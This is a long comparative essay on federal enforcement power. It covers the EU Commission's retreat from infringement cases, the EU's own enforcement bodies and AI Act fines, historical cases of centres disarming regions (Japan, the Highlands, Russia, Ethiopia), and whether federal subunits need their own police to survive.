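Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, counted the Commission's infringement actions over four decades. Letters of formal notice rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, and referrals to the Court from 15 to 259. By 2018 new cases had fallen by 67 per cent and referrals by 87 per cent, although the Union had gained 13 members since the start of 2004.

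Kelemen and Pavone attribute the fall to "forbearance", a deliberate choice not to enforce the law. They interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders. Several gave similar accounts of José Manuel Barroso, who became Commission president in late 2004. They said he went to summits hoping to win support for new laws, and prime ministers shouted at him about infringement cases his officials had opened without telling him. Barroso brought enforcement under tighter political control. From 2008 the Commission usually began with a private dialogue called EU Pilot, which most of its enforcement staff opposed. Officials then put less work into building cases because they expected the politicians to drop them.

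Kelemen and Pavone test this account against other explanations. If governments had become more law-abiding, complaints from the public should have fallen, but they reached record levels. If the Commission had been saving its effort for big cases, more of its cases should have gone to larger panels of judges, but they did not. The Commission won about 90 per cent of its cases both before and after 2004, so it had not been choosing safer ones.

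Another possibility is that people like the Sturgeons took over the work. The political scientist Hofmann argues that the Commission encouraged this, and finds that the Court's infringement judgments are back at their 1980s level while cases from national courts have greatly increased. Kelemen and Pavone reply that the two kinds of case had risen together for decades. Waters (2023), in *The EU Commission*, blames the Union's repeated crises for limiting what the Commission could do, and adds that the European Parliament and citizens can make enforcement easier or harder. That explanation is compatible with forbearance, since the Commission most needs governments' votes during a crisis. Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether the Commission has loosened its control at all, though Condinanzi also coordinated the Italian government's handling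 of infringement cases.

The Commission's explanation is that dialogue works better than formal cases. In 2014 it credited the fall in formal cases to EU Pilot. The European Commission's *Enforcing EU law* (2024), a reply to the auditors' report of the same name, says dialogue is often the most effective way to get compliance. The Commission refused the auditors' request to report each year on whether it meets its own deadlines, because it thought this might reward speed over thoroughness.

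The auditors' figures partly support it. Between 2012 and 2023, 74 per cent of EU Pilot dialogues ended with the government complying, but the dialogues that ended in 2023 had taken 28 months on average. DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people* reports the Commission's claim that it closed over 1,000 cases that year because governments had complied. The auditors describe a clean-up that year, in which the Commission's central office urged departments to take decisions on stalled cases or propose closing them. The Commission can also close a case when the government has fixed only part of the problem, or none of it. In 2023 it referred 82 cases to the Court, more than double the 34 of 2016 but under a third of the 2004 figure.

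Kelemen and Pavone distinguish forbearance from a lack of what Mann called infrastructural power, which matters for the claim about capacity. The Commission had no police in 1990 either, when its enforcement was growing. After 2004, it became more reluctant to anger governments whose votes it needed for new laws.

### Inspectors, guards and prosecutors of its own

The Union has meanwhile acquired staff who enforce some of its law directly.

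| Body | Staff, roughly | What it can do itself | What it needs from national officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's competition department | 900 | Search company offices without warning, and fine companies up to 10 per cent of turnover | Police if a company resists, and a judge's permission to search a home |
| Frontex (border guards) | Up to 10,000 by 2027, of whom 3,000 its own employees | Check travellers and patrol borders, with weapons if the host country agrees | The host country's consent, its orders and usually the presence of its guards |
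| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 160 prosecutors in the member states, plus headquarters | Investigate and charge fraud against the Union budget | Police, courts and prisons |
| Europol | 1,500 | Analyse data and help national investigations | Any arrest, search or other use of force |
| Anti-Money Laundering Authority | Over 400 by the end of 2027 | Supervise and fine about 40 high-risk financial firms, from 2028 | Staff for its joint teams, and supervision of all other firms |

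The European Commission's competition inspectors come closest to working without national authorities. In 2006 they sealed a room overnight at an office of the energy company E.ON in Munich and found the seal broken in the morning. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million for the broken seal alone. If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the national government has to help them, with police if necessary. A national judge may check that the force is not excessive but may not question whether the inspection is needed. Fines also ultimately depend on national officers. The Union has no bailiffs, so if a company won't pay, those of its own country have to collect the money. Large companies nearly always pay or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal.

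The Digital Markets Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms. The Italian institute IAI notes persistent reports, however, that the Commission softened its enforcement to avoid provoking American tariffs. Because the Commission has its own enforcers, it does not depend on national administrations, but other governments can still put pressure on it.

Frontex looks more like a federal force, since its officers wear a Union uniform and can carry guns. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to triple its corps to 30,000 officers. That would still be only one for every fifty or so national police officers, and under the present rules they would take orders from the country where they serve. If a failing border endangers the whole passport-free area, the member states' ministers can order a Frontex operation there, but a country that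 refuses to co-operate faces only border checks by its neighbours. In January 2021, a month after the Court's first asylum judgment against Hungary, Frontex suspended its work there, which was the most it could do, since its officers couldn't have made Hungary accept asylum claims.

The European Public Prosecutor's Office has more reach into governments. Its prosecutors in each country are national prosecutors who also work for the Union and can instruct national police. At the end of 2024 it had 2,666 open investigations involving an estimated €24.8 billion of damage. But a government may decline to join, as Hungary's did under Orbán, and a national authority decides which office handles a disputed case. When police arrested Croatia's health minister in November 2024, both the European office and the national anti-corruption office were investigating him. Croatia's chief state attorney gave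 the case to the national office over the European prosecutors' protests. India's Enforcement Directorate, by contrast, could arrest a sitting chief minister without the state's consent.

Europol is weaker still, because the Union's treaties allow only national authorities to use coercion. Von der Leyen has promised to double its staff and make it a truly operational police agency, but it could not make arrests without a treaty change.

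### Who can fine an AI company

The Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, divides enforcement between the Union and its member states. The Commission does not need national officers to act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

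National authorities enforce most of the other rules. If a Spanish company uses software built on one of those models to read its employees' emotions at work, which the Act generally bans, a Spanish authority has to find out and act. The maximum fine is higher, at 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, but imposing it depends on the authority having the staff and the will to investigate. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

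This division matches the one in the table. The Union enforces its law alone where there are few targets, all with large revenues, and most of the evidence is in documents or computers. It relies on member states where enforcement means visiting thousands of workplaces or physically stopping people at a border. Its direct powers could therefore grow a good deal without giving it much control over ordinary residents.

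### Protection or defiance?

The EU's dependence on national officials may protect member governments, the reading Justice Breyer favoured in *Printz*, because the EU has to write laws those officials can accept and listen when they object. It may also let any government ignore rules that all the others keep. Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, calls the Commission's record of using its enforcement powers "spotty at best". Hofmann cites Gerda Falkner's report of growing doubts about whether infringements can be stopped at all against a government's will.

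The second reading fits Hungary better. The treaties oblige member states to apply Union law, so unlike American states, they have no right to withhold their officials. Hungary therefore kept its policy by breaking the law and paying for it. This protected the government, but people at the border lost a legal right that Hungarian judges and officials should have upheld.

Falkner's doubts are too strong as a general description, though, because few cases get as far as a fine. Governments mostly comply even though the Union can't force them to, presumably because they want the others to comply too and because their own courts apply Union law. They seem to defy the Union mainly when a policy is worth more to them at home than the money they lose. These are a small share of cases, but they can include the most serious ones.

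The first reading is harder to test, because member governments also sit in the Council, which has to approve nearly all Union laws, and the Commission can't easily take powers that they don't want to give. Their votes may protect them more than their officials do, and Hungary's new government seems to think so. Emarat Al Youm's *المجر تساوم بروكسل بورقة الهجرة لاستعادة أموالها المجمدة* (2026) reports that Magyar means to use his veto over the Union's next long-term budget to get back the money already deducted for the fine. He said in July that he expected to succeed because the budget requires unanimity.

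## What followed when centres disarmed or absorbed regional powers?

Hungary's prime minister can bargain over the European Union's budget because the Union cannot dismiss his government or take over his police. Other centres have done both to regions that opposed them, as Papen did to Prussia. Japan's imperial government abolished its regional lordships in 1871. The British parliament took weapons and courts from the chiefs of the Scottish Highlands after a rising in 1745. Russia and Ethiopia have taken powers from their regions in this century. Japan and Britain were not federations, but their regional lords had armed followers and courts, which is more than most federal subunits have had.

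### Japan pays off its lords

Until 1868 the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, shared the government of Japan with some 270 lords. Each lord's domain had its own taxes, laws, officials and hereditary soldiers, the samurai. Samurai and their families made up about one in twenty Japanese. In 1868 samurai from a few western domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. The new government had hardly any troops of its own, because the men who had won the war belonged to the domains.

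In 1869 the lords of four Japanese domains, including Satsuma and Chōshū, offered their land and people to the emperor. The government accepted, told the other lords to do the same, and appointed each lord governor of his old domain, with a tenth of its revenue as his income. Little changed locally, except that the lords were now appointees who could be dismissed. Early in 1871 Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa lent the government somewhat under 10,000 men as an imperial guard. On 29 August the emperor summoned the lords who were in Tokyo and told them the domains had been abolished.

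The former lords had to live in Tokyo, but they kept their incomes, and the government took over their domains' debts and the samurai's pay. Many domains were close to bankruptcy, a few had already asked the government to dissolve them, and no lord fought. The government replaced the domains with prefectures and appointed their governors, often from elsewhere. It disbanded the domain troops and in 1873 introduced conscription, under which farmers' sons took over the samurai's military role.

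The samurai's pay still took up about a third of the government's revenue. In 1876 the government banned them from wearing swords in public and replaced their pay with bonds. A former lord's bonds were worth about 60,000 yen on average and earned him about 3,000 yen a year. Most samurai got bonds worth about 400 yen, which earned less than 30 yen a year, too little for a family to live on.

The revolts came from the samurai. Several thousand rose in Saga in 1874, before the bonds, and smaller groups rose in three other places in autumn 1876. The largest revolt began in 1877 in Satsuma, the domain the government had absorbed least. Its governor was a local man, its own samurai filled the offices, and it reportedly sent no taxes to Tokyo. When the government tried to remove the munitions stored there, followers of Saigō Takamori, who had brought Satsuma's troops to Tokyo in 1871, seized the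 depots. Saigō marched north with about 13,000 men, and the new army of some 60,000 did not defeat him until September.

Little regional autonomy survived. From 1879 the prefectures had elected assemblies, but the central government appointed their governors until 1947.

### Disarming the Highlands three times

In 1724 General George Wade, sent by the king to inspect the Highlands, estimated that the region had 22,000 men fit to bear arms and that 12,000 of them would follow chiefs hostile to the crown. Chiefs could call men to fight because many tenants held land in return for military service, by law or by custom. Chiefs and other Scottish lords also owned courts, called heritable jurisdictions because they passed from father to son. The most powerful of these courts could try almost any crime except treason. Many sheriffs also inherited their office.

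Parliament first tried only to disarm the clans, in acts of 1716 and 1725. Loyal clans largely obeyed, while hostile ones handed in rusty guns and hid the good ones. So when Charles Edward Stuart landed in 1745 to reclaim the throne his grandfather had lost in 1688, the clans that might have opposed him were poorly armed. His army reached the English Midlands before turning back, and the Duke of Cumberland destroyed it at Culloden in April 1746.

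Cumberland's soldiers then burned houses and drove off cattle across the Highlands. A third disarming act imposed a fine for keeping weapons and transportation for a second offence. It also banned Highland dress for men. Parliament ended landholding in return for military service and, from March 1748, abolished nearly all heritable jurisdictions throughout Scotland, whichever side their owners had taken. Salaried sheriffs, trained lawyers appointed by the crown, took over their work.

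The treaty that united Scotland with England in 1707 had protected these courts as property, so Parliament compensated their owners, except for rebels. It paid about £152,000 in total, including £21,000 to the Duke of Argyll, the government's main ally in the Highlands.

The Highland clans did not rise again. Scotland kept its own private law, courts and church, but the clan chiefs were now only landlords, and many of their descendants evicted tenants whose fathers had fought for the chiefs. Others served in the British army. Simon Fraser had led his clan in support of the Stuarts, and the government had beheaded his father. In 1757 he raised more than a thousand men for the war against France, and in 1774 he got most of the family's estates back.

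Disarming failed twice on its own and succeeded on the third attempt, when the chiefs' courts and military tenures were also abolished. But that attempt followed a crushing defeat and a military occupation, so it is hard to say how much the loss of the courts added.

### Russia takes the governors before the police

In the 1990s Russia had 89 regions, most of which elected their own governors. Forty-six signed treaties with the central government, and Tatarstan used its treaty to keep much of the tax it collected. Only Chechnya, which had declared independence, had an army. The police were formally federal, but governors paid part of the cost of policing and had a say in choosing police chiefs.

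On 13 May 2000, six days after becoming president, Vladimir Putin grouped Russia's regions into seven federal districts and sent an envoy to supervise each. Five of the envoys came from the army, police or security services. That summer one law allowed him to dismiss governors who broke federal law, and another removed all governors from the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. The Council at first rejected the plan, since the governors were voting on their own removal, but it gave way within weeks. From 2001 the president no longer needed a region's consent to appoint its police chief. In December 2004, three months after terrorists seized a school at Beslan and more than 330 people died, parliament abolished elections for governor.

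Moscow took control of the police last. A 2011 reform shifted all police funding to the federal budget, and in 2016 Putin moved the riot police into a new National Guard that reports to him.

Governors mostly cooperated, partly because many were approaching the end of their last permitted term and could stay on under the new system if the president appointed them. Tatarstan's president, Mintimer Shaimiev, who had bargained hardest in the 1990s, was reappointed by Putin and stayed in office until 2010. Tatarstan's treaty expired in 2017 and nothing replaced it.

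Russia restored elections for governor in 2012, but candidates need signatures from local councillors, most of whom belong to the ruling party. In 2018 voters in Khabarovsk, in the far east, still chose Sergei Furgal over the ruling party's governor. Federal agents arrested him in July 2020 on charges over old murders and flew him to Moscow. He had no police of his own. Tens of thousands of people protested for weeks, but a court later sentenced him to 22 years in prison.

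Russian forces began reconquering Chechnya in 1999, and Putin then put Akhmad Kadyrov in charge, a former separatist who had changed sides and brought armed men with him. After a bomb killed Kadyrov in 2004, his son Ramzan took over the militia and became head of the republic in 2007. Ramzan's fighters wore federal uniforms and drew federal pay, and federal subsidies covered most of Chechnya's budget. But in 2015, after police from a neighbouring region killed a suspect in Grozny, the Chechen capital, Ramzan told his officers to shoot at any outside force that operated there without his knowledge.

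No other Russian governor could have given that order. Tatarstan had more money and a better administration than Chechnya, yet it lost its special status without a fight, which supports the view that force protects a region. In Chechnya, however, force protected the ruler's freedom from federal supervision, and residents whom his men abducted or tortured had no federal officer to turn to.

### Ethiopia dissolves the special forces

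Ethiopia's constitution gives the army and a federal police force to the centre but allows each regional state its own police (The Global Observatory, 2021). The states went further and built "special police" that looked more like small armies. An essay for the Wilson Center traces them to the Somali region in the early 2010s, where the federal government backed a force against insurgents, and most other regions copied it. According to the European Institute of Peace, no law specifically provided for these forces, but regional governments came to treat them as part of self-government as they lost trust in the federal government. Fiseha's *Federalism and Security* describes a race to build them.

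The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the northern state of Tigray, had dominated Ethiopia's national government for 27 years when Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018. In 2019 Abiy merged most of the ruling regional parties into one Prosperity Party. The TPLF refused to join and held its own regional election in 2020, against federal orders. The federal government and the TPLF were at war from November 2020 to November 2022, and the special forces of Amhara, the state to the south, fought on the federal side. AFP's *Ethiopia's Tigray rebels seize airports, clash with govt forces* gives the African Union's estimate of about 600,000 dead.

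In the peace agreement signed in Pretoria, the TPLF accepted an interim administration in place of its own government, and in January 2023 it began handing over its heavy weapons. It kept most of its soldiers. Kurtz (2026), in *The Tigray Region in the Grey Zone between War and Peace*, reports that about 274,000 people in Tigray registered to leave the armed forces, but only some 63,000 had completed the process when it stalled in 2025. At times the interim administration spent more than half its budget on fighters who were still waiting to leave. These fighters far outnumbered the federal police, who estimated their own strength at around 30,000, as Clingendael reported in 2016.

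Meanwhile, in April 2023, the federal government announced that all regional special forces, including those that had helped it, would join the national army or the federal or regional police. The aim was to build "one strong and centralized army", as quoted in Garowe Online's *Ethiopia to integrate regional special forces into 'centralised army'*. Within about ten days the government declared the integration complete. The Wilson Center essay argues that this violated the constitution's division of powers over security.

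Amhara's government belonged to Abiy's party and went along with the order, but many of its soldiers did not. They had fought beside the federal army, and their region still held western Tigray, which the Tigrayans wanted back. Some took their weapons to Fano, an Amhara militia, and by August 2023 the fighting was serious enough for the federal government to declare a state of emergency. The fighting has not ended. Mereja Media's *ACLED counts 130 political violence events in Amhara in October* (2026) reports the latest monthly figure from ACLED, a group that monitors conflicts, which had counted 51 such events in September. The violence stays fairly local because Fano is split into many groups, some of which have fought each other.

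Tigray returned to war as well. The TPLF brought back its 2020 parliament in May 2026 and pushed out the interim leader. On 20 September it formed an alliance with six other groups, including its old enemies in Fano, to remove Abiy's party from power, according to Boston 25 News' *Renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia effectively shatters peace deal*. Fighting with the federal army began three days later, and by early October the TPLF had left Mekelle, Tigray's capital.

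The federal government then installed a six-month caretaker administration. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Establishes Six-Month Caretaker Administration in Tigray*, it may run routine services and prepare an election under federal direction, but may not decide anything of long-term importance. Federal troops and their Tigrayan allies hold Mekelle and most of the large towns. allAfrica's *L'armée fédérale se rapproche toujours plus de la frontière avec l'Érythrée* (2026) describes them pushing towards the Eritrean border at the end of November. Within days, however, Tigrayan fighters were back in rural areas of the north-west, reportedly from Eritrea, according to Mereja Media's *Tigray Defense Forces re-enter rural northwestern Tigray*. Formally, the other states keep their governments and ordinary police.

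### Soldiers first or offices first?

| Region | What the centre took first | What it took later | Armed revolt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's domains | The lords' independent titles (1869), then their governments (1871) | Domain troops (from 1871), samurai swords and pay (1876) | Yes, 1874–77 |
| Scottish Highlands | Weapons (1746) | Courts and military tenures (by 1748) | No |
| Russia outside Chechnya | Governors' seats in parliament (2000) and their elections (2004) | What remained of their influence over the police (by 2012) | No |
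| Tigray | Heavy weapons (from January 2023) | The regional government (March 2023, and again in 2026) | Yes, 2026 |
| Amhara | Political control, through the ruling party (2019) | Special forces (2023) | Yes, from 2023 |

In Japan, Amhara and most of Russia, the centre gained political control before it disarmed or absorbed regional forces. In the Highlands and Tigray, it had to win a war before it could change anything. Neither order reliably prevented revolt. Russia's governors lost their independence before they lost the police, and no revolt followed, but in Amhara the same order ended with disbanded soldiers going to war.

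What armed men could expect from the change is a better guide to what followed. The Amhara fighters still had a territory to lose and neighbours they feared. Japan's samurai were losing their profession and most of their income. Furgal's supporters in Khabarovsk were also angry, but they were civilians.

Japan's central government took over the lords' offices before it disarmed them, but it already had some soldiers when it did so. The imperial guard reached Tokyo months before the emperor abolished the domains. The lords had seen the shogun fall and had no reason to think they would do better, and the guard never had to march on any of them. Russia's federal government also already had the army and the security service. So a centre can take political control of a region before the region loses its force, but probably not before the centre has enough force to make refusal look hopeless.

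These cases include only regions that a centre tried to absorb. Any region whose soldiers deterred a government from trying would be missing, because there would be no decree or war to record. The cases therefore can't show how often regional force deters a centre, and they probably make it look like a weaker deterrent than it is. Comparing regions under the same centre helps a little, because one government was deciding about all of them. In both Japan and Russia, the region that kept its own armed men held out longest, though Satsuma lasted only six years before losing everything in a war.

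### What the money bought

Cavour sent an army to take over southern Italy, and his successors spent years fighting rebels there. Japan's government instead paid its regional lords, which separated them from the men who might have fought for them. Lords who held government bonds and lived in Tokyo needed the new government to survive to keep receiving interest, and they were far from their old soldiers when the revolts began. The samurai who rebelled in Saga and Satsuma had leaders, but not the lords their families had served for centuries, and there was no general rising of the domains.

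The bonds came to about 174 million yen, roughly four times what the government spent defeating Satsuma. But Satsuma was one domain among some 260, and fighting even a tenth of them would have taken money and soldiers that the government did not have in 1871.

Absorbing regional elites can also give the centre people who know how to govern the region. Shaimiev could deliver Tatarstan's taxes and votes, which an outsider backed by an army might not have managed. Ethiopia's government has tried something similar. An analyst cited in Mereja Media's *Who controls Tigray?* says most of the five executives who run Tigray's caretaker administration left the TPLF when it split in 2025. Getachew Reda, who led the interim administration after Pretoria, now advises the prime minister. But such recruits may bring few followers with them, which would explain why those in Tigray needed the federal army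 to get back into Mekelle.

Ordinary fighters can be easier to win over than their commanders. Kazziha (2026), in *Ethiopia sets up Tigray caretaker government as ex-fighters seek return to civilian*, quotes Filmon Gebreselassie, a day labourer who had disarmed after the 2022 agreement. When the TPLF called him back to his unit in 2026, he stayed at home to raise his children. He and others were registering in Mekelle for help returning to civilian life, which he had been unable to do before the programme stopped. If the centre had processed most of the 274,000 fighters by 2025, the TPLF might have had a much smaller army to call on.

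Putin bought off Chechnya's leader and let him keep his men. Ethiopia may avoid a similar outcome with the Tigray Peace Force, made up of former TPLF fighters who now fight on the federal side. Mereja Media's *Tigray Peace Force disarmament* reports that the force has told its members to go to rehabilitation centres in the first days of December and hand in their weapons. An official of the caretaker administration said that they may then join the regional police or the federal army, but the federal government has not commented publicly on the force's future. Separately, the caretaker administration has suspended the disarmament of Tigray's local militia because members of the security forces were taking the weapons for themselves.

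## Can a federation last when its subunits hold no force?

Ethiopia's federal government met armed resistance in Amhara when it dissolved the regions' special forces. Austria's nine Länder have no soldiers or police, so its federal government could not face that problem. Sturm describes a centre that holds the police, the military and all judicial powers, although the Länder have also had administrative courts since 2014. Yet Austria has been a federation for most of the past century, so a federation can last even when its subunits command no armed people.

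The table compares eleven federations and leaves out armies because the centre commands the army in all of them. The nearest exceptions are the American National Guard in peacetime and Brazil's state military police, which the constitution treats as an army reserve.

| Federation and starting year | Who commands most police | Who mostly carries out federal law | Courts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
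| United States, 1789 | States and cities | Federal officials, with states running many programmes | Separate state and federal courts | Civil war, 1861–65 |
| Switzerland, 1848 | Cantons and cities | Cantons | Cantonal courts below federal ones | No break |
| Canada, 1867 | Provinces, eight of which hire the federal force | Federal officials, though provinces prosecute most crime | Provinces run most of them, but the centre appoints senior judges | No break |
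| Brazil, 1891 | States | Both | State and federal courts | Dictatorship, 1937–45 and 1964–85 |
| Australia, 1901 | States | Federal officials | State and federal courts | No break, but states lost income tax in 1942 |
| Austria, 1920 | Centre | Länder, under federal instructions | Centre, apart from Land administrative courts | Dictatorship, then German annexation, 1934–45 |
| Germany, 1949 | Länder | Länder | Land courts below federal ones | No break |
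| India, 1950 | States, alongside large central forces | States | One hierarchy, with senior judges formally appointed by the centre | About 130 central takeovers of states |
| Nigeria, 1954 | Centre | Federal officials | State and federal courts | Military rule, 1966–79 and 1983–99; civil war, 1967–70 |
| Malaysia, 1957 | Centre | Federal officials | Centre, apart from Islamic and native courts | Singapore expelled in 1965; emergency powers against Sarawak (1966) and Kelantan (1977) |
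| Belgium, 1993 | Centre and municipalities | Federal officials | Centre | Regions have gained powers |

Four of the seven federations whose subunits command police have an unbroken record, compared with one of the four whose subunits do not. That one is Belgium, which has been a federation only since 1993. The difference gives the weak claim a little support, but Nigeria and Malaysia also differ from Switzerland and Australia in wealth and colonial history.

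### Provinces that gave up their police

Canada is the most useful case because several provinces once had police forces and gave them up, mostly to save money. Saskatchewan did so in 1928; Alberta, Manitoba and the three Maritime provinces in 1932; and British Columbia in 1950. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, took over under contract, and the provinces now pay most of the cost.

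Ottawa did not use the opportunity to take over provincial powers. It also stopped using its strongest legal power over the provinces, which allowed it to annul any provincial law within a year. It had annulled 112 laws by 1943, including several from Alberta in the 1930s, and has annulled none since. In 1980 Pierre Trudeau's government claimed a larger share of oil revenue, and Alberta's premier, Peter Lougheed, responded by cutting the province's oil production. The two governments reached a settlement in September 1981. Lougheed could cut production because the province owned most of the oil, and it made no difference that the police in Alberta's small towns were federal.

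During a loggers' strike in 1959, Newfoundland's premier asked for 50 more Mounties, which he believed the province's policing contract allowed. The federal government refused, and the head of the force resigned in protest. The province kept all its constitutional powers but lost some of its ability to govern its own territory.

A defender of the strong claim could reply that Ontario and Quebec, which have about 60 per cent of Canada's population, still have provincial police. Ottawa would find it hard to annul Alberta's laws without alarming Quebec, so Alberta may benefit from Quebec's strength. This argument is plausible and close to Madison's general alarm, but if it is right, a subunit can be safe without force of its own.

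This reply doesn't work for Austria, where no Land has police. In 2001 the Constitutional Court ruled that more villages in Carinthia must have place-name signs in Slovene as well as German. Jörg Haider, the governor, refused to put them up, and in 2006 he had some signs moved a few metres to get round the rulings. A compromise ended the dispute in 2011. The federal government controlled all the police and could instruct Carinthia's officials, but it let Haider carry on. One likely reason is that the federal coalition depended on a party he led until early 2007.

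### Police who answer to the capital

Federal control of the police has mattered more in Malaysia and Nigeria. In 2009 the federal opposition coalition governing the Malaysian state of Perak lost its majority when three assembly members withdrew their support, and the sultan refused to call an election. Federal police kept members out of the assembly building that March, so they met under a tree. In May men in plain clothes dragged the Speaker, who belonged to the ousted side, out of the chamber. Malaysia's highest court later upheld the new state government, so the police may not have changed the outcome, but a state police force would probably not have locked out its own Speaker.

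In March 2025 President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria suspended the governor and legislature of Rivers, an oil-producing state, for six months and sent a retired admiral to run it. The governor had no police force with which to resist. Twenty years earlier, as governor of Lagos, Tinubu had resisted a president. In 2004 President Olusegun Obasanjo withheld federal money for Lagos's local councils because Tinubu had created new ones. The Supreme Court ruled that Obasanjo had no right to do this, but he kept withholding much of the money until he left office in 2007. Lagos withstood the loss because it had become good at collecting its own taxes.

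Nigeria may now give its states police. THISDAY's *Tinubu Receives State Police Constitution Alteration Bill From N’Assembly Wednesday* (2026) reports that all 36 state assemblies had approved a constitutional amendment before it reached Tinubu on 18 November. According to Axadle's *Nigeria Takes Further Steps Toward Establishing State Police*, the plan needs further legislation. The federal police would keep responsibility for terrorism, cybercrime and borders, while state forces would enforce state law and investigate local crimes. Supporters want a faster response to kidnappers and armed gangs, and opponents fear that governors will use the new forces against rivals.

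Tinubu's support for the plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that a central government always wants a monopoly of force. His federal police can't keep order across the 36 states, and he seems to have decided that he needs the governors' help more than he fears their police.

### Was the centre restrained by something else?

Those who think subunits need their own force can say that these central governments never wanted to take over their subunits, or held back for other reasons. This argument works best for Belgium, where the regions have gained powers through bargains between Dutch and French speakers. No Belgian government has tried to take those powers back by force, so the country's record is little evidence that regions can do without force of their own. In Malaysia, Sarawak's votes restrain the central government. The state has no police of its own, but its parties helped form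 the national government after the 2022 election, and it has since bargained hard for control over its gas.

These replies explain why the subunits were safe, but if votes, courts or oil can protect a subunit that has no police, then force is not necessary. The table provides no similar evidence against the claim that subunits need their own administration. Every subunit in it has officials, offices and some revenue of its own, so none of these federations shows what would happen without them.

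Australia's states have always had their own police, but this hasn't protected all their powers. In 1942, during the war, the federal government took over income tax from them, along with their tax offices and staff. The High Court upheld the scheme, and the states have never levied the tax again.

### What armed subunits cost

Switzerland's present federation began with a war between its cantons. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a military league, the Sonderbund, after radicals had twice sent armed volunteers against the government of Lucerne. A majority of the other cantons ordered the league to disband, and in November 1847 a federal army of about 100,000 men defeated it in less than a month, in a war that killed about a hundred people. The 1848 constitution then barred the central government from keeping standing troops and barred each canton from keeping more than 300 without federal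 permission, not counting its police. Cantons still largely decide how to train and arm their police, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Cantonal police corps*.

In the winter of 1860–61, before the American Civil War, southern militias seized federal forts and arsenals while the regular army had only about 16,000 men, most of them in the West. State forces therefore gave the secessionists a head start. But state forces also helped to save the Union, since Abraham Lincoln's first step was to call out 75,000 militia from the loyal states. New armies that both sides raised later did most of the killing in the war, which left at least 620,000 soldiers dead.

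Nigeria's experience suggests that disarming subunits in advance doesn't rule out civil war. The Eastern Region had no army when massacres of easterners began in 1966. Eastern soldiers in the federal army went home, and the region's military governor built an army around them for the breakaway state of Biafra. Between half a million and three million people died in the war that followed, mostly of hunger.

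The best statistical work on rival armed forces concerns coups. A ruler who fears his army may set up a presidential guard or militarised police force outside its command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers an incentive to resist the coup, and less because it stops plotters from co-ordinating.

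Counterbalancing doesn't deter coup attempts, though. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that it can provoke them by causing resentment in the army, and that it makes a coup more likely to escalate into civil war. The type of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she finds that a new popular militia or intelligence service raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while a new presidential guard or militarised police force has no clear effect. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, according to the same review.

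De Bruin studied forces that rulers set up for their own protection, and a governor's police may behave differently because they don't answer to the ruler. In Brazil, state police gave governors influence over whether coups succeeded, and governors used it both to resist coups and to support them. In 1961 the military ministers tried to stop Vice-President João Goulart from becoming president. Leonel Brizola, governor of Rio Grande do Sul, put his state's military police on alert and rallied the public by radio, and the local army commander joined him. Goulart took office, with reduced powers. Three years later the governor of Minas Gerais committed his police to the coup that overthrew Goulart.

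### Loyalty, elections and courts

Levy (2007), in *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties*, proposes people's loyalty to their provinces as a safeguard that needs no force. He argues that real federations don't fit the usual justifications. If the aim were to let people choose among competing local governments, a country would want many small provinces with adjustable borders, but real provinces are few, large, hard to change and often tied to an ethnic or cultural group. Levy thinks these features make sense if the purpose is to offset a tendency towards centralisation, because people will defend a province they feel they belong to. He traces the idea to Montesquieu, Tocqueville and the *Federalist* essays.

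Spain isn't formally a federation, but Catalonia has its own parliament and a police force of about 17,000. In October 2017 Madrid dismissed the Catalan government after it declared independence, and the Catalan police obeyed Madrid. That December, voters again gave the pro-independence parties a majority in the regional parliament, and Catalonia had its own government back by June 2018. Voters' loyalty seems to have done more for Catalan self-government than the police did. But Madrid had called that election, so Spain's commitment to elections also deserves credit.

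Austria is harder for Levy to explain. Forum of Federations' *Republic of Austria* describes a largely homogeneous population whose Land borders don't separate different peoples. Levy could reply that the Länder are weak for this reason and that Tyroleans are attached to Tyrol anyway, but this comes close to assuming whatever degree of loyalty fits the outcome. He doesn't treat strong provinces as good in themselves, and in *Federalism and the Old and New Liberalisms* (2006) he argues that a more federal constitution isn't automatically a freer one.

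In *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, the political scientists Robert Kaufman, Daniel Kelemen and Burcu Kolcak tested whether federations better resist elected leaders who dismantle democracy. They compared 105 countries that were democracies at some time between 1974 and 2021. Democracy declined markedly in 4 of the 18 federations (22 per cent) and 17 of the 87 unitary countries (20 per cent). About half of the decliners in each group became autocracies. The decline was faster and deeper in the federations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

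With so few federations, the comparison could easily miss a real effect. If federalism halved the risk, we would expect about two federations to decline instead of four, and a difference of two countries could arise by chance. The study also measures democracy rather than the survival of subunits' powers. Its four case studies are more informative about what might protect a subunit.

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that states can hold back a would-be autocrat only if they control important functions, such as courts, policing and elections, and if enough states are run by opponents or independent-minded members of the ruling party. The United States met both conditions in 2020. Republicans fully controlled 22 states, which had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 needed to win, and Donald Trump and his allies lost 61 of their 62 lawsuits over the result. India met neither condition, and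 the BJP and its allies went from governing five states in 2013 to 21 of 29 in 2018.

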